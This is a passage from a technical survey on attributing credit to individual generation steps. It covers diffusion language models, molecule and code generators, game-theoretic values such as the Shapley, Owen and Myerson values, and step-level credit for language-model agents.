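In *Mask-Aware Policy Gradients for Diffusion Language Models*, Raajesh, Shah and colleagues (2026) found that scoring the order can help. Their decoder chooses positions at random, favoring confident tokens, and they limit changes to the token and position probabilities separately. Their method raised accuracy from 83.3 to 85.9 percent on GSM8K and from 50.1 to 52.8 percent on MBPP, compared with an otherwise matched method that scored only tokens. They also construct a case in which a change to the model would increase the expected reward, but the token gradient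 in that direction is zero because only the order matters. Scoring the order therefore does not always cause the collapse seen in the FEROM experiment, but neither study identifies which difference in method prevents it.

### Methods that keep one order

*Revolutionizing Reinforcement Learning Framework for Diffusion Large Language Models* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents TraceRL, which trains a model on the path it actually took to generate a text. TraceRL can merge consecutive steps to save computation. The paper first tests whether order matters by fine-tuning Dream-7B on worked solutions. Training on the model's preferred paths gave 54.4 percent on MATH-500, compared with 45.1 percent for random masks when the network processed the same number of tokens. In reinforcement learning, TraceRL raised a four-billion-parameter model's score on MATH-500 from 70.2 to 75.6 percent. It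 can also use a second network to estimate the value of each step, so that different steps get different credit. This credit is specific to the sampled path and isn't averaged over other orders in which the same text could have been written.

In *The Flexibility Trap*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose JustGRPO, which makes the masked diffusion model write from left to right during training. With the order fixed, the chain rule gives the exact probability of each text, so ordinary GRPO applies. After training, the model can still fill several blanks at once.

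They argue that a free choice of order can make a model explore less. They gave LLaDA 1,024 attempts at each HumanEval problem. It solved 21.3 percent of the problems when writing from left to right but not when choosing positions by confidence, and the reverse was true for 0.6 percent. In a separate test on mathematics, the confidence rule tended to postpone words such as "Therefore" and "Since", which often determine where an argument goes next. Such a word is much easier to predict once the text on both sides is in place, so log-probability would assign it much more credit if the model wrote it before the text that follows than if the model filled it in afterward.

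Su and colleagues compared FEROM with JustGRPO after training all of LLaDA's parameters. FEROM used half as many evaluations per response and scored 87.1 percent to JustGRPO's 89.1 on GSM8K, 44.8 to 45.1 on MATH-500, and 48.8 to 49.4 on HumanEval. The gap was much larger on MBPP, where FEROM scored 43.4 and JustGRPO scored 52.4. A left-to-right order also makes credit unambiguous, but only by fixing what each token is compared with, as a canonical order does.

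Turok and colleagues' DUEL framework applies when a fixed rule chooses the next position before the model draws any tokens. Each text then has only one reveal order. To find the text's exact probability, a program reruns generation, inserts the true token at each chosen position, and adds up their log-probabilities. In the two-blank example, a rule that picks the position with the most confident prediction always starts on the right, so *ac* has probability $0.9 \times 2/3 = 0.6$. FEROM would have nothing to average here, since its decoder can follow several orders only because it compares randomly drawn candidates.

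DUEL evaluates models rather than training them, but it shows how much the assumed order can matter. Under the usual estimate, a bound that assumes a random reveal order, masked diffusion models needed about 16 times as much computation as autoregressive models to predict text equally well. With DUEL's exact probabilities, the factor fell to about nine.

### What a readable credit score would need

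FEROM only updates the model's parameters and doesn't produce a credit score for a person to read. Like ordinary GRPO, it gives every token in a response the same reward signal. The edge occupancies describe when the model probably revealed a token, but not whether the token improved the answer.

A credit score would also need a value $v(S)$ for each partly revealed text. The occupancies could then weight the marginal contributions of position $i$:

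$$\text{credit}_i = \sum_{S} \mu(S,i)\left[v(S+i) - v(S)\right].$$

This is a random-order value that uses the model's own order distribution. Suppose *ac* is worth 1 and every partial text is worth 0. The left position comes last in 10/11 of cases, so it gets a credit of 10/11, and the right position gets 1/11. Weighting the two orders equally would give each position 1/2. The split is unequal because the decoder usually starts on the right, even though both tokens are equally necessary to the text.

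In *DTCA*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate a token's effect by revealing it on its own and recording how much the model's confidence rises at the remaining blanks. Verbs raised it most on average, while words such as "the" and "of" had less effect. To reduce noise, the method averages the gains for each part of speech and uses these averages to adjust the training signal by up to 20 percent. It therefore gives all verbs the same weight, whatever effect a particular verb had. *DACA-GRPO* (2026) similarly scores each step by the change in the model's predictions along one sampled path. Neither score measures how much a token contributed to the reward, since a model can become more confident in a wrong answer.

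The expected reward from each partial text would measure that contribution more directly. In *CORD*, Zhou, Jia and colleagues (2026) gave LLaDA some of the correct tokens for GSM8K solutions and let it fill in the rest. LLaDA solved 37.2 percent of the problems without help, up to 67.4 percent when given the opening lines of the correct reasoning, and fewer than 20 percent when given the same number of correct tokens at random positions. A correct token can therefore lower the expected reward, and so have a negative marginal contribution, if it appears before the model can use it.

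As with molecules, calculating these values would take a lot of computation. At four sampled completions per state, a single path through a 256-token response would take 1,024 completions. FEROM's batches also skip the states between one token and the next, so a program would have to restore them. Researchers would then have to change individual tokens and check whether the reward changes as expected from the credit, a test that none of these training methods includes.

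## When the kind of step changes: atoms or fragments, top-down or left-to-right code

Averaging over orders requires a fixed set of steps. An atom-by-atom generator builds acetanilide in ten steps and a fragment-by-fragment generator builds it in three, so the two have no orders in common. Each average covers only one generator's steps, and the two averages can give the same part of the molecule different credit even if both generators use the same scores.

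### Two atoms in one step

Suppose a score is 1 once a molecule contains atoms a, b and c, and 0 before that. If the atoms can be added in any order, each comes last in a third of the orders and gets 1/3 of the credit. Now suppose a generator adds a and b together as one fragment. Only two orders remain, and the fragment comes last in one of them, so it gets 1/2, although its two atoms got 2/3 between them when added separately.

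Game theorists call this the Harsanyi paradox. Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga (2008) explain in *The Axiomatic Approach to Three Values in Games with Coalition Structure* that players whose agreement is essential to a deal do better by bargaining separately than by joining forces. Larger groups lose more by joining. If acetanilide scored 1 when complete and 0 otherwise, its ring of six carbons would get 6/10 of the credit as separate atoms but 1/3 as a fragment. The nitrogen, which is a fragment by itself, would go from 1/10 to 1/3.

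Merging can also raise a group's credit. Suppose any two of the three atoms are enough for a score of 1. Each atom still gets 1/3, because all three have the same effects. But the fragment containing a and b earns the whole score alone, so it gets 1 and c gets 0.

The ordinary Shapley value splits each dividend (discussed in the earlier section on averaging) equally among the parts that share it. If $k$ of those parts are in the fragment and $m$ are outside it, the fragment's atoms together get $k/(k+m)$ of the dividend, while the merged fragment gets $1/(1+m)$. These shares are equal only if $k = 1$ or $m = 0$, so merging changes a fragment's total only through joint effects that involve at least two of its atoms and at least one atom outside it.

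One possible remedy is to weight each fragment by its size. Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga study two values that do this. Both values restore the 2/3 when the score needs all three atoms, but not when any two atoms are enough, because the fragment still gets 1.

No correction based only on the scores of whole fragments can always recover the atoms' total. Suppose the score requires a and c but not b. The fragment and c still score 0 separately and 1 together, just as when all three atoms are necessary, but a and b now get only 1/2 between them because b gets nothing. Telling the two cases apart requires scoring half a fragment, which the fragment generator never builds.

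The figure of 2/3 for the pair is also debatable. In *Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games*, Kępczyński and Skibski (2025) propose removing the members of a group one at a time and adding up the credit each has when it is removed. If a is removed first, its credit is 1/3 and b is left with none, so the pair gets 1/3.

They argue for this method with an example in which A and B together produce one unit of a good, and C and D together produce another unit. Both summing and merging give the pair A and B the same credit as the pair A and C, even though losing A and B destroys only one unit and losing A and C destroys both.

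### Owen's value

In 1977 Guillermo Owen proposed a way to divide credit among individuals who belong to groups. According to *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022), the *Owen value* is calculated like the Shapley value, but only from orders in which the members of each group follow one another. If a and b form a group and c is alone, four of the six orders qualify:

| Order | Atom that completes the set |
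|---|---|
| a, b, c | c |
| b, a, c | c |
| c, a, b | b |
| c, b, a | a |

The credits are 1/4 for a, 1/4 for b and 1/2 for c. The atoms of the fragment now add up to the fragment's own credit. This holds in general, as He, Shan and Zhou (2025) note in *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value*. They also give a formula in terms of dividends:

$$\omega_i = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{\Delta(T)}{m_T\,|T \cap G_i|}.$$

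Here $G_i$ is the group that contains $i$, and $m_T$ is the number of groups with at least one member in $T$. The formula splits each dividend equally among those groups, then splits each group's share equally among its members in $T$.

Owen's value resolves the mismatch in only one direction. It divides the credit each fragment receives from the fragment generator among that fragment's atoms, but an atom generator with no groups still gives each atom 1/3. It also requires scores for some partly built fragments, such as c with a but without b.

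The Owen value is not fully symmetric. Atoms a and c have the same effects in the example, yet c gets twice as much credit. Owen's axioms require equal treatment only for equivalent members of the same group and for equivalent groups, whatever their sizes, so anyone who uses the value needs a reason for the grouping. Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensions of Power*, recommend treating features as a set only when they form a real semantic or operational unit. In their fraud-detection example, a location mismatch, a foreign internet address and the use of a VPN belong together because all three describe a suspicious login.

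### Where fragments come from

A chemist might choose fragments for similar reasons, but a generator's design determines its steps. In *Pretraining Generative Flow Networks with Inexpensive Rewards for Molecular Graph Generation*, Pandey, Subbaraj and colleagues (2025) built a GFlowNet with five types of action: add a heavy atom, add a bond, set a property of an atom, set a property of a bond (such as whether it is single or double), or stop. Acetanilide needs at least ten actions for its atoms, and more to close the ring, set the double bonds and stop.

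Fragment generators also differ in how they divide construction into steps. *TacoGFN* (2023) uses separate actions to add a fragment, choose which of its atoms forms the connecting bond, and end construction. Building acetanilide from three fragments takes three additions, up to four choices of atom (one at each end of two bonds) and a stop. *Binding Mode Matters* (2026) uses a single action to select a site on the partial molecule, a fragment, and a site on that fragment. If a fragment is useful only in the right position, *TacoGFN* can credit the choice of position separately, which isn't possible when one action makes all the choices.

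The model in *FragFlex* (Park and Koes, 2026) starts with one fragment, adds others and decides which ones are connected. It selects the atoms that form the bonds only at the end, and if it finds several valid molecules, it picks one at random. Until then, the partial object may match several molecules with different properties, so it has no single score.

The size of a step can vary even within one molecule. The model in *Learning to Extend Molecular Scaffolds with Structural Motifs* (Maziarz, Jackson-Flux and colleagues, 2021) can add either a single atom or a whole fragment from a vocabulary of the most common fragments in its training data. Suppose a score requires two six-membered rings, and only one is in the vocabulary. If the one fragment and the six separate atoms can be added in any order, the common ring gets 1/7 of the credit and the rare ring gets 6/7. Adding the rare ring to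 the vocabulary would give each ring 1/2.

Developers have good reasons to make such changes. Maziarz and colleagues found that molecules generated from scratch resembled the training data more closely as the vocabulary grew. An explanation based on step credit could therefore change because developers improved the model, even though the molecule being explained stayed the same.

Some generators use overlapping fragments. In *Hierarchical Generation of Molecular Graphs using Structural Motifs* (2020), neighbouring fragments share atoms, so they don't form the separate groups that Owen's value requires. The flow methods of Algaba and colleagues extend Owen's two-stage procedure to overlapping groups and allow the order within each group to be restricted. A shared atom can then join one group when it is already present in another, so a state must record separately how much of each group is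 present.

### Top-down and bottom-up programs

Two systems can build a syntax tree from the same parts and still have no order in common. In the statement `return a * b`, the return node is above the multiplication, which is above the two variables. The model in *A Syntactic Neural Model for General-Purpose Code Generation* builds such trees from the top down, using one type of action to apply a grammar rule and another to write a token such as a variable name. A bottom-up system starts with the variables, joins them with the multiplication, and adds the return node last.

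Suppose that the score is 1 for the complete tree and 0 before that, so that only a node that can come last gets credit. Giving every valid order equal weight produces these credits:

| Construction rule | return | `*` | `a` | `b` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-down | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Bottom-up | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Connected growth from any node | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Any order | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

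The bottom-up orders are the top-down orders in reverse. The two systems share only the empty state and the finished tree, because every top-down state after the first step contains the return node, and a bottom-up state contains it only at the end. Pooling the two sets of orders with equal weight would give the return node 1/2 and each variable 1/4. But the multiplication would still get no credit, and the equal weights would be another arbitrary choice.

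The third row is for a builder that can extend the tree upwards or downwards, as the rules in *Learning to Synthesize* allow. The multiplication gets no credit there either, for the same reason that the middle carbon of ethanol gets none.

Even within one system, the shape of the tree affects the credit. Top-down construction of `a * b + c` must start with the addition, which leaves eight valid orders. The variables `a` and `b` each come last in three of them and `c` in two, so the credits are 3/8, 3/8 and 1/4. All three variables are equally necessary to the expression, but `c` can be added as soon as the addition is in place, while `a` and `b` can be added only after the multiplication.

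The two directions can also lead to different scores for partial programs. A bottom-up system can run the finished expression `a * b` on test inputs before building the code around it. At the same stage, a top-down system has a template with gaps, and it must fill them or estimate their contents to score it.

### Brackets and keywords

A left-to-right code generator writes brackets, keywords and operators as separate steps. In Python, `return a * b` and `return (a * b)` have the same syntax tree, so they give the same result. If the score is 1 when the short function from the first section passes its tests, the last token gets all the credit, which is `b` without the brackets and `)` with them.

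Averaging over all token orders, as one could for a masked diffusion model, removes this oddity but creates another. If the function fails while any of the fourteen tokens in its body is missing, each token gets 1/14 of the credit, and the four in the return line get 2/7 together. Adding the brackets doesn't change the computation, but it raises the return line's share to 3/8, because the line now has six of the sixteen tokens.

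If each line is a group, Owen's value gives every line 1/3 in both versions. Each token of the return line gets 1/12 without the brackets and 1/18 with them, so this makes credit comparable across the two versions for lines but not for tokens. Programs also have nested groups, such as expressions within statements. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* mentions the Winter value, an extension for such hierarchies, and *ShapBPT* (2026) applies the same idea to regions of an image.

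Grammar-based generators have the opposite problem, because some of their steps write no text. For example, the step that opened three slots for statements in the short function produced no token to credit, although one could credit the whole body.

### Steps that leave no part behind

Some steps leave nothing in the finished object. A stop action, for example, ends construction without adding anything, and its credit depends on how partial objects are scored. If each partial molecule is scored as a molecule, stopping doesn't change the score and gets 0 credit. If partial objects count as 0 and only finished objects are scored, stopping gets credit for the whole score.

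If the value is the expected reward, stopping can get negative credit. In the earlier scaffold example, the expected score at AB was 4 for a builder who adds C half the time. Stopping there gives a score of 2, so the stopping step gets a credit of $2 - 4 = -2$. This credit reflects the missed chance to add C, not any part of the molecule.

This choice can come up repeatedly in *Evaluating GFlowNet from partial episodes for stable and flexible policy-based training* (2026), because any partial molecule can also be a finished one. Other generators choose the size in advance. InVirtuoGen, which Kaech, Wyss and colleagues (2025) present in *Refine Drugs, Don't Complete Them*, draws the length of a string before generating its contents, so there is no later stop action to compare with the choice of length.

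Ring-closure digits are easier to match with parts of a molecule. A SMILES generator, such as the one in *Synthesizable Molecular Generation via Soft-constrained GFlowNets with Rich Chemical Priors* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), writes cyclohexane, which has six carbon atoms, in eight steps as `C1CCCCC1`. If a score depends only on having a ring, the final digit gets all the credit. In a graph generator, the credit goes to the action that adds the closing bond, and in a fragment generator it goes to the step that adds the whole ring.

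These credits agree once the two digits are matched with the bond they represent. An average over token orders must also group the digits, or one bond counts as two contributors. Some fragment generators also close rings in a separate step. In *De Novo Molecular Generation via Connection-aware Motif Mining* (2023), a step can merge two connection sites to form a new ring without adding a fragment.

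Edits and deletions make credit harder to assign. InVirtuoGen starts from random tokens and takes a number of steps that doesn't depend on the length of the string. It may change every position at every step, so later steps can overwrite a token several times. A masked diffusion model that never revises its tokens reveals each position exactly once.

The scaffold example shows what a deletion does to credit. Suppose that a builder adds A, B and C and then deletes B, leaving AC. The values along the path are 0, 1, 2, 6 and 2:

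| Step | Value after the step | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Add A | 1 | 1 |
| Add B | 2 | 1 |
| Add C | 6 | 4 |
| Delete B | 2 | −4 |

The total is 2, the correct score for AC. But the two steps involving B have a combined credit of −3, even though B isn't in the finished molecule. Building AC directly would give A and C a credit of 1 each. The extra 3 that C gets on the longer path comes from its interaction with B, which is no longer there.

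Deletions also make it impossible to weight all paths equally. If the builder can add B, delete it and add it again, infinitely many paths lead to the same molecule, so no probability distribution can give them all the same positive weight. An object-level explanation can avoid this problem by ignoring the actual path and averaging over the ways to build the finished molecule without deletions.

Some models with delete actions don't have this problem. Pandey and colleagues' generator has four kinds of deletion, all in its backward policy, which takes finished molecules apart. *FragFlex* deletes fragments only when preparing training examples, and adds them during generation.

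### What two systems can compare

Total credit is comparable across two systems if they give the finished object the same score and start from states of equal value. The second condition can fail for a model like InVirtuoGen, which starts from a random string rather than an empty one.

Comparing parts requires groups that are compatible with the steps of both systems. Naudot and colleagues warn that changing the grouping changes the game, so scores from different groupings are not directly comparable. A chemist could instead use the smallest groups for which no step in either system adds atoms from more than one group. For the atom and fragment generators of acetanilide, these are the three fragments. Each fragment would then count as one contributor in both systems, with the same scores and the same order distribution. Adding up the atom generator's credits for each fragment wouldn't work,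 because the ring would get 6/10 in the atom system and 1/3 in the fragment system.

Sometimes the only total left to compare is the one for the whole molecule. One fragment generator might build acetanilide from aniline (the ring with the nitrogen) and an acetyl group, while another uses the bare ring and an acetamide group (the nitrogen with the acetyl). The nitrogen belongs to a different fragment in each, so any group that contains it must also contain the ring and the acetyl, which together make up the whole molecule. A finer comparison would treat the ring, the nitrogen and the acetyl group as separate contributors, but it would need scores for combinations that at least one of the generators never makes.

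For programs, it often works to assign credit to whole statements. Brackets then count as part of the expression they enclose, and the nodes of a subtree count as part of the statement that contains them. The distribution over construction orders must still match, because a rule that puts the return statement last can give it all the credit even when each line is a single contributor.

If the groups, scores and order distribution all match, the credits must be equal, whichever generator built the object. Comparing credits in this case can support an object-level explanation, but it can't show a difference between the generators. The credits can differ if the scores are expected rewards, because those depend on the generator.

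Interactions can also determine the groups. *Shapley Sets* (2023) finds groups by decomposing the function it explains, instead of looking for correlated features in the data. If no joint effect spans two groups, each group's total credit is the same in every order, whether a system builds the group in one step or ten. But when a score needs a, b and c together, all three atoms belong to one group, so the atom generator and the fragment generator are certain to agree only on the three atoms' total credit.

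## Credit that does not refer to an order

One can explain a finished molecule's score without knowing how it was built, by measuring how the score changes when parts are removed. In the scaffold example, removing either B or C lowers the score by 4. Removing the scaffold A lowers it by 6 if the loose substituents are worth nothing. These numbers don't depend on any order, but they also don't divide the score among the parts. They add up to 14, while the molecule scores 6, because each removal also destroys the joint effect of the parts.

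### The Myerson value

The *Myerson value* divides the score of a connected structure among its parts. Roger Myerson introduced it in 1977, in *Graphs and Cooperation in Games*, for players who can cooperate only through the links of a graph. In a molecule, the players are atoms or fragments and the links are bonds. Each connected set of parts has a value $v$, and a disconnected set $S$ gets the sum of the values of its connected pieces $K$:

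$$v_G(S) = \sum_{K} v(K).$$

The Myerson value is the ordinary Shapley value calculated from $v_G$.

Suppose B and C are each worth 0 alone. They don't bond to each other, so the pair is also worth 0 without A. The credits are then 3 for A and 1.5 for each substituent. Unlike the ordinary Shapley value, the Myerson value doesn't require a separate score for the pair without a scaffold.

A graph can restrict a game in two ways, as Béal, Rémila and Solal (2010) explain in *Compensations in the Shapley value and the compensation solutions for graph games*. The graph can determine what a disconnected coalition is worth, which leads to the Myerson value, or it can rule out disconnected coalitions, as the averages over construction orders do.

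The *average tree solution* lets pieces form separately and join later, as a bottom-up system builds a program. Each part takes a turn as the last to arrive, and every other part arrives once the branches beyond it are complete. In each turn, a part's credit is the value of the piece it completes minus the values of the pieces it joins. If A comes last, it joins two worthless fragments and gets all 6. If B comes last, A has already joined C for a credit of 2, and B gets 4.

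| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over orders that start with A | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Average over connected growth from any fragment | 1.5 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Average tree solution | 3.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Myerson value | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The scaffold gets three times as much credit from the Myerson value as from the orders that start with it, because the Myerson value also counts how much B and C lose without a scaffold.

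*GStarX* (2022), which presents a method for explaining graph neural networks, states the two properties that uniquely determine the Myerson value. *Component efficiency* requires the credits in each connected piece to sum to the value of that piece. *Fairness* requires that breaking a link changes the credit of the two parts it joined by the same amount. For example, breaking the bond between A and B lowers A's credit from 3 to 1.5 and B's from 1.5 to 0. The paper cites criticisms of the Myerson value and instead uses the Hamiache–Navarro value, which replaces fairness with a condition called associated consistency.

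The Myerson value avoids two oddities of averaging over construction orders. If a score is 1 for ethanol and 0 for anything smaller, the Myerson value gives each of the three atoms 1/3, whereas averaging over atom-by-atom growth orders gives the middle carbon 0. If a chain of inert atoms is attached to B, both substituents still get 1.5.

An atom that adds nothing itself but links A to C still gets credit, because removing it disconnects C. If C counts only when this linker attaches it, the linker and C get about 1.08 each, and B falls to 1.25. That is reasonable if C can't attach any other way, but less so if a chemist could bond C directly to the scaffold.

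Homberg, Modlich and colleagues (2025) applied the method to chemistry in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks with Myerson Values for Cheminformatics Approaches*. In a small example from the documentation of Chemprop, a package for predicting molecular properties, a network learns from ten molecules to output 1 if a molecule has a hydroxy group (an oxygen bonded to a hydrogen) and −1 otherwise. For phenol, a ring of six carbons with a hydroxy group, it outputs 1.048. The method divides this output among the atoms, giving 0.81 to the oxygen, 0.61 to the carbon next to it, and between −0.20 and 0.04 to each of the other five carbons.

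Getting a credit for the whole ring still requires combining these numbers. *Fragment-Level Graph Encoding for Interpretable Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) compares four ways to do so, by summing or averaging either the signed credits or their magnitudes over the ring's atoms. The ring's total is lower than the oxygen's 0.81 if we sum the signed credits (0.23) but higher if we sum their magnitudes (1.15).

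An exact calculation covers every subset of the parts, so Kang and colleagues, who used at most ten fragments per molecule, needed no more than 1,024 model evaluations for each molecule. Chemprop's documentation recommends exact calculation only for molecules with up to about 20 heavy atoms, and sampling for larger ones. The Myerson value also applies only to parts of the finished object, so it gives no credit to a stop action or to a fragment that the builder later deleted.

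### What stands in for a missing part

The credit for a removed part depends on what takes its place. When RDKit breaks a bond, it fills the free position with a hydrogen. *Fragment-Level Graph Encoding for Interpretable Molecular Property Prediction* warns that this gives a fragment's atoms an artificial environment, which can cause errors in any rule that depends on the number of hydrogens. If a hydrogen replaces B, B's credit is relative to hydrogen. Replacing B with a methyl group could give it a different credit.

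A neural network can also leave the gap open where a fragment was removed. Kang's team switched off the fragment's atoms but kept everything else as it was in the whole molecule, including the neighbours' hydrogen counts. They compared this with hiding the atoms from the network altogether. One test used an artificial property that gives each atom a weight based on its immediate surroundings, so the correct credits are known. For the same trained model, the correlation with the correct credits was 0.977 with atoms switched off and 0.986 with atoms hidden. When the property depended on fragment types instead, the correlation was higher with atoms switched off (0.735) than with atoms hidden (0.672).

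These tests also count against Myerson's rule for disconnected pieces, which adds up a separate prediction for each piece. The figures above come from showing the network all the remaining pieces at once. With atoms switched off, adding up separate predictions gave lower correlations on all three properties tested, including 0.916 instead of 0.977 for the property based on surroundings. This is surprising, because the partial molecules in the model's pretraining were all connected. One possible reason is that each separate prediction adds error.

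### Joint terms left undivided

All the methods in the table divide the extra 3 that B and C produce together. One could instead report four numbers: 1 for A, 1 for what B adds to A, 1 for what C adds to A, and a joint term of 3 for having both B and C. These are the dividends from the section on averaging, which Grabisch notes are also called the Möbius transform. They describe combinations of parts, so they explain the object rather than the steps used to build it.

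The list contains more information than a single credit for each part. The value of any state is the sum of the terms whose parts are all present. Removing B therefore lowers the value by $1 + 3 = 4$.

The main drawback is the number of terms, which can reach 1,023 for ten parts that can appear in any combination. Some terms are also hard to interpret. Suppose any two of three atoms are enough for a score of 1. Each pair then has a term of 1, and the three atoms together have a term of −2, which only corrects for counting the same success three times.

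Errors also grow with the size of the combination. When all combinations are allowed, the term for a set $T$ of $k$ parts is a sum of $2^k$ values with alternating signs:

$$\Delta(T) = \sum_{S \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|S|}\, v(S).$$

If a predictor makes independent errors of typical size $\varepsilon$, the error in the term for $k$ parts is about $2^{k/2}\varepsilon$, or $32\varepsilon$ for ten parts. Stopping at pairs keeps the list short and more accurate but can miss important effects. In the checksum strings described earlier, two symbols interact only once a third is in place, so a list of single symbols and pairs would not show how they depend on each other.

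The terms also depend on which partial objects have values. If B and C were worth 3 without a scaffold, the joint term of 3 would belong to that pair, and the term for all three parts would be 0.

### A range instead of a single credit

To explain steps rather than parts, one can report the range of each step's credit across orders. Grabisch calls the list of credits from one order a marginal worth vector, and the set of all such lists and their weighted averages the *Weber set*. In the scaffold example, the two orders give A, B and C the credits (1, 1, 4) and (1, 4, 1), so B's credit ranges from 1 to 4. Its average credit stays within this range whatever probabilities are assigned to the two orders.

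A wide range means that any single credit for the step depends heavily on the chosen order. It doesn't show which other steps are responsible, and separate ranges don't show how credits vary together. For example, B and C can each get 4, but never in the same order, because their credits always sum to 5. A narrow range can also mislead. The two assignments in the short function get 0 in both valid orders, although the function fails if either is missing.

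With precedence constraints and no negative interactions, a step's credit can't fall as more steps come before it. Two comparisons are therefore enough to find the range of its credit, one with the step added as early as possible and one with it added as late as possible. B's credit ranges from 1, when it is added to A, to 4, when it is added to AC.

In general, however, the extremes can occur anywhere, and sampling may miss them. If eight inert atoms are attached to B, uniform undoing puts C before B with probability 1/512. A sample of 100 orders then has an 82 percent chance of giving B a credit of 1 every time.

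A trained model's inconsistency can also widen the range, so it helps to report how much the total varies. Guidotti and Puglioli did this for finished molecules by subtracting the lowest predicted probability from the highest among several drawings of the same compound.

### Sequences that differ only by swaps

Many valid orders differ in ways that don't affect credit. In the study of parallel processes, a standard way to group such orders is to declare certain pairs of actions independent and treat two sequences as equivalent if swapping adjacent independent actions can turn one into the other. Each class of equivalent sequences is a *Mazurkiewicz trace*. *Global Protocols under Rendezvous Synchrony* (2026) uses traces to analyse communication protocols and defines an alphabetical order on sequences, which can select one representative from each trace.

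Suppose the builder can also attach a part D that always adds 1, whatever other parts are attached. B, C and D can follow A in six orders. If D is independent of B and C, but B and C are not independent of each other, these orders form two traces, one with B before C and one with C before B. Swapping adjacent independent steps does not change any step's credit, so credit is the same throughout each trace. Checking one order from each, such as A, B, C, D and A, C, B, D, is therefore enough to find the range.

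Much depends on which steps are called independent. Because the construction rules allow B and C to swap, a programmer might declare them independent and treat all six orders as one, even though B's credit is 1 in three of those orders and 4 in the other three. Traces can remove duplicate orders, but they don't determine how to divide the credit for an interaction between steps.

### Merging states from several attempts

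Language-model agents often take different routes through the same states as they carry out tasks over many actions. GRPO gives every step in an attempt the same credit, based only on whether the attempt succeeded. *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution* (Cheng, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that this credit can be very inaccurate. Early in training on simulated household tasks, about 22 percent of the steps in failed attempts made progress, while about 65 percent of the steps in successful attempts did not.

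Their method, GraphGPO, combines eight attempts at a task into one graph and merges identical states. It then finds the distance $d$ from each state to success, which is the smallest number of steps along any path in the graph. An action that leads to state $s'$ earns

$$R = r\,\omega^{\,d(s')+1},$$

where $r$ is the reward for success and $\omega$ is a discount between 0 and 1. GraphGPO compares this with the rewards for other actions from the same state. A useful action in a failed attempt can therefore get positive credit if another attempt reached the state it led to and went on to succeed.

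GiGPO, an earlier method, also groups identical states, but it credits each action by the outcome of the attempt it was part of. The table gives success rates in percent on household tasks, online shopping and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The household and shopping results are for a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the Sokoban results are for a vision-language model with three billion.

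| Method | Household tasks | Shopping | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 77.9 | 71.4 | 67.1 |
| GiGPO | 90.9 | 73.8 | 76.9 |
| GraphGPO | 92.7 | 78.7 | 87.0 |

GraphGPO's lead over GiGPO on household tasks is not much larger than the variation between random seeds, but its lead on Sokoban is large. Building the graph and calculating the credit took 0.04 percent of training time.

This kind of credit is assigned to steps, but it does not depend on how the state before the step was reached. If a molecule generator used it, the step from methanol to ethanol would get the same credit whether methanol came from methane or from water. The SMILES prefixes `OC` and `C(O)` would also have the same value if the program recognized both as methanol. The credit for adding an oxygen could still vary with when it is added, because adding it to ethane and adding it to methane are different steps.

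The method depends on different attempts reaching the same states. If only one action from a state appears in the data, that action's graph-based credit is zero, so Cheng's team also includes the ordinary GRPO credit. GraphGPO treats a state as a failure if no sampled path leads from it to success, although a successful path may exist that the eight attempts missed.

### Passing credit back along dependencies

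Another approach passes credit back from the result to the steps it depends on. *Giving Credit Where It's Due* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents RECAP, which does this for mathematical reasoning. A language model labels how each step in a solution uses earlier ones: as necessary support, as useful context, or only by restating them.

The final answer starts with a credit of 1, and each step $j$ passes its credit back to the earlier steps it uses:

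$$\text{credit}_i = \sum_j \frac{\gamma_{ij}}{\sum_k \gamma_{kj}}\,\text{credit}_j.$$

The weight $\gamma_{ij}$ is highest for support, lower for context and zero for restatement.

In the short function, the return statement would be the final step, with a credit of 1, and each assignment would get 1/2. Swapping the assignments would not change these credits, and unlike under the precedence Shapley value, neither assignment would get 0. The credits show how much of the result depends on each step. They sum to 2, so they don't divide the function's score.

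They also don't account for whether the result is correct, so a mistake can get a lot of credit if later steps rely on it. RECAP therefore multiplies the credit by a factor based on how much each step changes the log-probability of the correct answer. That change is the step's marginal contribution in the order the model wrote the solution, so the credit again depends partly on order.

With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, RECAP was 2.0 to 3.7 percentage points more accurate than GRPO on four benchmarks, and its solutions were 8 to 31 percent shorter. With a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, it was 2.0 to 5.4 points more accurate, but its solutions were somewhat longer.

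A further test on the Qwen model suggests that the dependencies themselves matter. When Zhou's team shuffled the dependency credits among the steps of each solution, average accuracy fell from 81.9 to 79.1 percent, close to the 78.3 percent without any dependency credit. Removing the log-probability factor lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points, so most of the gain came from the dependencies.

The result depends on which labeller draws the graph. When three language models labelled the same GRPO solutions, the share of steps with no path to the final answer ranged from 19.5 to 25.3 percent. This should be less of a problem for code, because a compiler can trace many of the links between variables and the lines that use them.

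### Averaging over symmetries

Explanations can also depend on arbitrary features of the input, such as the numbering of a molecule's atoms. Crabbé and van der Schaar prove that averaging can remove this dependence. Let $\mathcal{G}$ be a finite group of transformations that leave the model's output unchanged. The averaged explanation

$$e_{\text{inv}}(x) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|}\sum_{g \in \mathcal{G}} e(g \cdot x)$$

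is then the same for every transformed version of $x$. If the explanation gives a score to each atom, one must match the scores to the original atoms before averaging.

The averaged explanation concerns steps or parts, whichever the original concerned. If steps can come in any order and $e$ gives their marginal contributions in one order, averaging over all reorderings gives the Shapley value. But construction rules can exclude some orders, and the remaining ones may not form a group. Ethanol, for example, has four valid orders, but a group of reorderings of three atoms can have only one, two, three or six members. The method is therefore better suited to averaging over numberings of a finished object than over the orders in which it could be built.

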